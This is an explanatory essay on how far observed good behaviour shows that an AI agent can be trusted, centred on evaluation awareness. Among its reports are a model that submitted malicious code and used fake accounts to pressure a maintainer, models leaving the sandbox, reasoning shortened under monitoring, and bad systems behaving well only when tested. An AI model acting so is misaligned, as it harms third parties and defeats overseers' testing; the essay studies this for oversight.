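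A related experiment, in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* by Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues, compared a human-like figure with a more technical display. Thirty people sat in a real car in a garage and watched films of city driving projected in front of it. A display above the bonnet showed a miniature model of the road and its hazards as the car supposedly detected them, an animated chauffeur who looked towards the same hazards, or only the car's indicators.

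The researchers had expected participants to trust the chauffeur most. Ratings straight after each drive did not differ significantly, but when participants compared all three displays at the end, they trusted the miniature road most and the indicators least. Eighteen wanted the miniature road in their own car and six wanted the chauffeur. They apparently cared more about seeing clearly what the car had detected than about seeing a friendly face. The comparison is not exact, because a symbol for a traffic light is easier to understand than the chauffeur's glance towards one.

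Human-like speech can affect behaviour without adding information. In a field experiment that Irlenbusch describes, a truck-sharing company's voice chatbot got 11% fewer responses from drivers when it disclosed at the start of a call that it was an AI. Adding fillers such as "um" and "er" to its speech reduced this loss. Fillers are not evidence that the chatbot's offers are good, and Irlenbusch warns that human-like cues can create false confidence.

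A language model's use of the first person can also lower trust. *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) found that expressions of uncertainty may reduce overreliance, but the exact words matter. According to tianpan.co's *Confidence Strings, Not Scores* (2026), people agreed less with wrong answers and became more accurate when the model wrote "I'm not sure, but…", while "It's not clear, but…" had no significant effect. This doesn't prove that the first person works better, because a significant effect and a non-significant one can be similar in size.

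If the difference is real, first-person wording may strengthen whatever the system expresses, so that "I'm not sure" lowers trust more than an impersonal warning and "I'm certain" raises it more than an impersonal assurance. Researchers could test this by giving people right and wrong answers in first-person and impersonal wording, some confident and some hedged, and asking how capable of thinking and choosing the system seems. Until someone does, designers have more reason to let a system write "I'm not sure" than "I'm certain", because an unnecessary warning about a booking costs the traveller $5 to check it, while a false assurance can cost $1,000.

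## Whether good behaviour counts when a system can tell it is being tested

An AI agent's explanation can leave out the real cause of its choices, so a careful user may prefer to judge the agent by its behaviour. But the user sees only how it behaves while observed, and relying on any system's track record means assuming that it behaves the same way when unobserved. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) calls this the "silent assumption" behind safety tests of language models.

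The performance view and the aims view disagree most sharply about whether good behaviour counts when a system can tell it is being tested. On the performance view, a long clean record is the best reason to trust a machine. Supporters of the aims view reply that a system with bad aims could build the same record if it recognised the tests and behaved well during them.

### Why a brake is easier to test

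A brake responds to the force on the pedal, the temperature of the discs and the wear on the pads. An inspector's presence makes no difference. A test in a dry workshop can still mislead a driver who lives somewhere wet, but engineers can fix that by testing the brake on a wet road.

Making tests more realistic is not enough for a system that can represent its own situation, including whether someone is testing it. Engineers can copy the weather, the traffic or a user's mailbox, but the result is still a test, and they can only make that hard for the system to recognise.

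Even fairly simple software can behave differently in a test. In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, software in diesel cars detected the official test and kept emissions low only while it lasted. The official figures were accurate for the laboratory but nearly useless for predicting emissions on the road. People at Volkswagen intended this, but a language model could pick up a similar tendency in training without anybody intending it.

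A driverless taxi's crash record depends less on the assumption that a system behaves the same way outside tests, because the record comes from ordinary trips. If companies report every crash honestly, it covers all of the taxi's driving.

### One hundred clean tasks

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI agent is bad, meaning that it has aims its user would reject. The user watches it do 100 tasks and sees no misbehaviour. Assume that a good agent never misbehaves, and let w be the chance that a bad one misbehaves in any watched task. A bad agent then has a (1 − w)^100 chance of producing this clean record, and the chance that the agent is bad becomes:

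0.1 × (1 − w)^100 / (0.1 × (1 − w)^100 + 0.9)

| Chance that a bad agent misbehaves in a watched task (w) | Chance that a bad agent does 100 clean tasks | Chance that this agent is bad after 100 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 1% | 37% | 3.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 9.1% |
| 0% | 100% | 10% |

The user sees the same record of 100 clean tasks in every row. That record is evidence of good aims only to the extent that a bad agent would have been less likely to produce it. A good agent is about 169 times as likely to produce it as the bad agent in the first row, but only 1.1 times as likely as the one in the third, so the record is strong evidence if bad agents are careless when watched and very weak evidence if they are careful.

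Watching more tasks helps, but slowly. If w is 0.1%, the user would need about 5,100 clean tasks to bring the chance down to 0.07%, and if w is zero, no number of clean tasks would lower it. The rule of three doesn't solve this problem, because it puts an upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour only in tasks like those the user watched.

The difference between the rows can change what the user should do. If a bad agent would misbehave in one unwatched task in five, at a cost of $1,000 each time, the expected loss per task is about $18 in the third row and 13 cents in the first. A $5 check that reliably prevented the loss would be worth paying for in the third row but not in the first.

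### How well models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to distinguish tests from real use. It describes an earlier benchmark that measured this ability in nine leading language models, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The highest score was 0.83, where guessing would score 0.5. Given one transcript from a test and one from real use, a model with that score would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. For transcripts of AI agents at work, the highest score was 0.95.

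In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, published results from its tests of new models. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 from before its release considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. (Such an evaluation tests whether a model acts as intended, including whether it respects the limits people have set for it.)

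A model can consider that it might be in a test without concluding that it is, and can conclude that it is without behaving differently. In the worst case, though, a bad system would behave perfectly whenever it considered the possibility. If it considered it in 96% of cases and misbehaved in 5% of the others, 100 clean tests would lower the chance that it was bad only from 10% to 8.3%.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently under observation. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning when researchers told them that a monitor was watching. This was a change in how they worked, but not in itself misbehaviour.

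A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* cites a finding that models without a written reasoning stage mention tests less than 1% of the time, yet do not clearly behave as if they were unaware of them.

Anthropic has also checked whether Mythos 5.2 recognises tests without saying so. In its automated audits, an investigator with tools for examining the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier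 Claude models.

Cheema fairly complains that Anthropic gives little idea of which way this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. The model might have chosen to behave better than usual, to point out that the scenario looked artificial, or to take a risk because nobody real could get hurt.

### The incident of July 2026

The last of these possibilities is a practical concern because a model can be wrong about whether a situation is real. In July 2026, AISI tested how well Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards for cybersecurity tasks were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

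In the worst case, the system submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

If the model took the maintainer for part of the simulation, it could have attacked him or her without being disposed to harm anyone real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* by running simulated versions of the incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

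Mythos 5's stated judgement was therefore a poor guide to its conduct. An examiner who had only asked the model whether such an attack was acceptable could have been reassured. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies.

Claude's behaviour was easier to excuse in a separate set of four incidents. Anthropic reports that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A system that is careful with real people but careless with simulated ones will do harm whenever it mistakes real people for simulated ones. Suspicion of a test can therefore lead to harm, although a user might expect it to improve a system's behaviour.

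Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model describes the situation as a simulation in its reasoning. The arithmetic supports them. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of being bad. A good system breaks the rules in one test in 1,000, and a bad one, which is cautious in tests, breaks them in one in 100. A single clean test lowers the chance that the system is bad to 9.9%, while a single violation raises it to about 53%. The violation would count for less if good systems often broke rules against people they took to be simulated.

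### Better results from a more suspicious model

Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to give a model access only to what it needs. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic acknowledges makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

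Training may have made the model better behaved, or the model may have become better at recognising tests. AISI and Anthropic had already disagreed over this in October, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes, when newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in replays of the July incident.

A rough calculation shows how much test awareness could matter. It assumes that the model never misbehaves when it is aware of a test, and that the scenarios are otherwise alike. If the model is aware of being tested in 43% of scenarios, an overall misbehaviour rate of 3.1% means a rate of 5.4% in the rest, which is still far below 39%. If it is aware in 96% of them, the rate in the rest is about 78%. Neither figure estimates what Mythos 5.2 does in real use, since the three percentages behind them come from different tests and measure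 different things. But the range is so wide that the low score alone cannot show whether the model behaves well when it is unaware of a test.

Anthropic nevertheless rates the risk of unsafe behaviour by Mythos 5.2 in high-stakes settings as low. Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed and often critical review. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases such judgements on the company's experience with earlier models and the way it trained the current ones, as well as on how the models behave in tests. One limitation the report lists is that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

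Unlike a clean record, evidence about training can change the calculation's starting point of 10%. In the example with w at 0.1%, good reasons to start at 1% instead would have the same effect as about 2,400 clean tasks. However, outsiders have to take the developer's word for most of those reasons.

### Sampling real use

A supporter of the performance view can accept all of this and still deny that a system's aims need separate treatment. They can argue that the rule for checking a machine's work was always to measure its error rate in the conditions where it is used, so tests that measure some other rate need to be improved.

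The most direct way to find out whether a system behaves as well in use as it does in tests is to check a random sample of its real tasks. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives an example of what this can add. Anthropic put an earlier model, Mythos Preview, through a 24-hour alignment review before using it widely inside the company, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, while the company was monitoring its staff's use of the model. The institute concludes that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the centre of efforts to keep control.

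Reviewers who check only a sample of an agent's real work can miss rare misbehaviour, and they find it only after it has happened. Suppose an agent does a million real tasks and misbehaves in one in 10,000. Reviewers who check a random 1% of the tasks have a 63% chance of seeing at least one violation, but about 100 will already have happened. They would also have to read users' emails and documents, which many users would object to.

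Sampling can also make a system with bad aims behave well, which is easy to mistake for evidence of good aims. If such a system behaves well whenever someone might be watching, and reviewers might be watching at any time, it will behave well all the time. Its users benefit, but only while the reviewing continues and works, so they are trusting the reviewers rather than the system.

AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* states that the quality of oversight "will determine how much we can trust them". The institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

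### Making tests more like real use

Researchers can also vary the conditions of a test until a model has few clues that it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes how AISI collected records of its own staff using Claude Code for ordinary work and compared them with its tests. This let the researchers separate two sources of suspicion, the task and the environment. They can correct an unrealistic environment, such as a folder of files that no real office would have. The task is harder to disguise, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that people probably do not yet give to these models. A model that understands its own position well could reasonably find a request for such work suspicious.

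The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a simpler check. Its developers compared how often their language model, Beam, mentioned being tested during safety evaluations with how often it did so in real use. The rates were similar, except in tests that tried to talk the model out of its safeguards. The report adds that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

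Making tests more realistic helps even if the system still recognises many of them. In the earlier worst case, a bad system that recognised 96% of tests still had an 8.3% chance of being in use after 100 clean results. If more realistic tests reduced recognition to 50%, that chance would fall to about 0.9%.

Another approach is to tell a model that a scenario is real in some trials and hypothetical in others, and see whether its behaviour changes. Cheema calls the desired result evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. This is a better goal than hiding tests from models, since an invariant model would remain trustworthy even after it learned to recognise every test. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its written principles for Claude. However, a model may not believe what researchers tell it, so unchanged behaviour in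 these trials is weaker evidence of invariance than it seems.

### Looking inside the model

Inspecting a model's internal activity could reveal that it recognises a test even when its words and actions don't show it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment with linear probes, simple statistical classifiers that researchers train on this activity. In all six models studied, a probe could distinguish test prompts from real ones, with scores above 0.7 at the best point in the network.

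Such a probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model acts on it. A driverless taxi's software may detect rain without changing how it drives. To show that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to trace the influence of that recognition on a particular choice, as Anthropic tried to do in its audits, or change the internal signal and see whether the behaviour changes too.

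Inspection can also give evidence of how a model understands its own actions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to pursue a user's goals, and that its internal activity suggested it was aware at the time that they were transgressive. If that reading is right, teaching the model which actions are forbidden would not have been enough to prevent them.

Inspection can be very useful without being highly accurate. Suppose a method flags 80% of bad systems and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. If it does not flag the agent in the third row of the table, the chance that the agent is bad falls from 9.1% to about 2.2%, a much larger change than the 100 clean tasks produced. But nobody knows the true error rates of these methods, because researchers have no collection of systems with naturally bad aims to test them on. Researchers can test them on models trained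 to have bad aims, but a method that finds aims that were trained in deliberately may miss ones that arise by accident.

If these methods work, supporters of the two views will nearly agree on what to measure, but they still disagree about what to do in the meantime. A supporter of the performance view could count a clean record in a system's favour until someone finds evidence against the system. A supporter of the aims view would say that users should limit a capable agent's access until there is some evidence besides the record. The second policy is safer for agents that can recognise tests, at least where a mistake would be hard to undo.

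### What a friendly voice changes

The value of a clean record depends on w, the chance that a bad system would misbehave in front of a witness. That chance depends on whether the system can recognise a test and behave differently because of it. A name or a voice can make a machine seem like an agent without giving it either ability, so seeming like an agent is not enough for the reasoning above to apply.

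A system's apparent personality doesn't show whether it can tell it is being tested. A talking doll with 20 recorded phrases has a lot of personality but can't tell a laboratory from a bedroom, while a booking agent with a plain text box may run on one of the most capable models in the world. If the agent's maker adds a warm voice and calls it Iris, the model's ability to recognise tests stays the same, so its 100 clean bookings count for as much as they did before.
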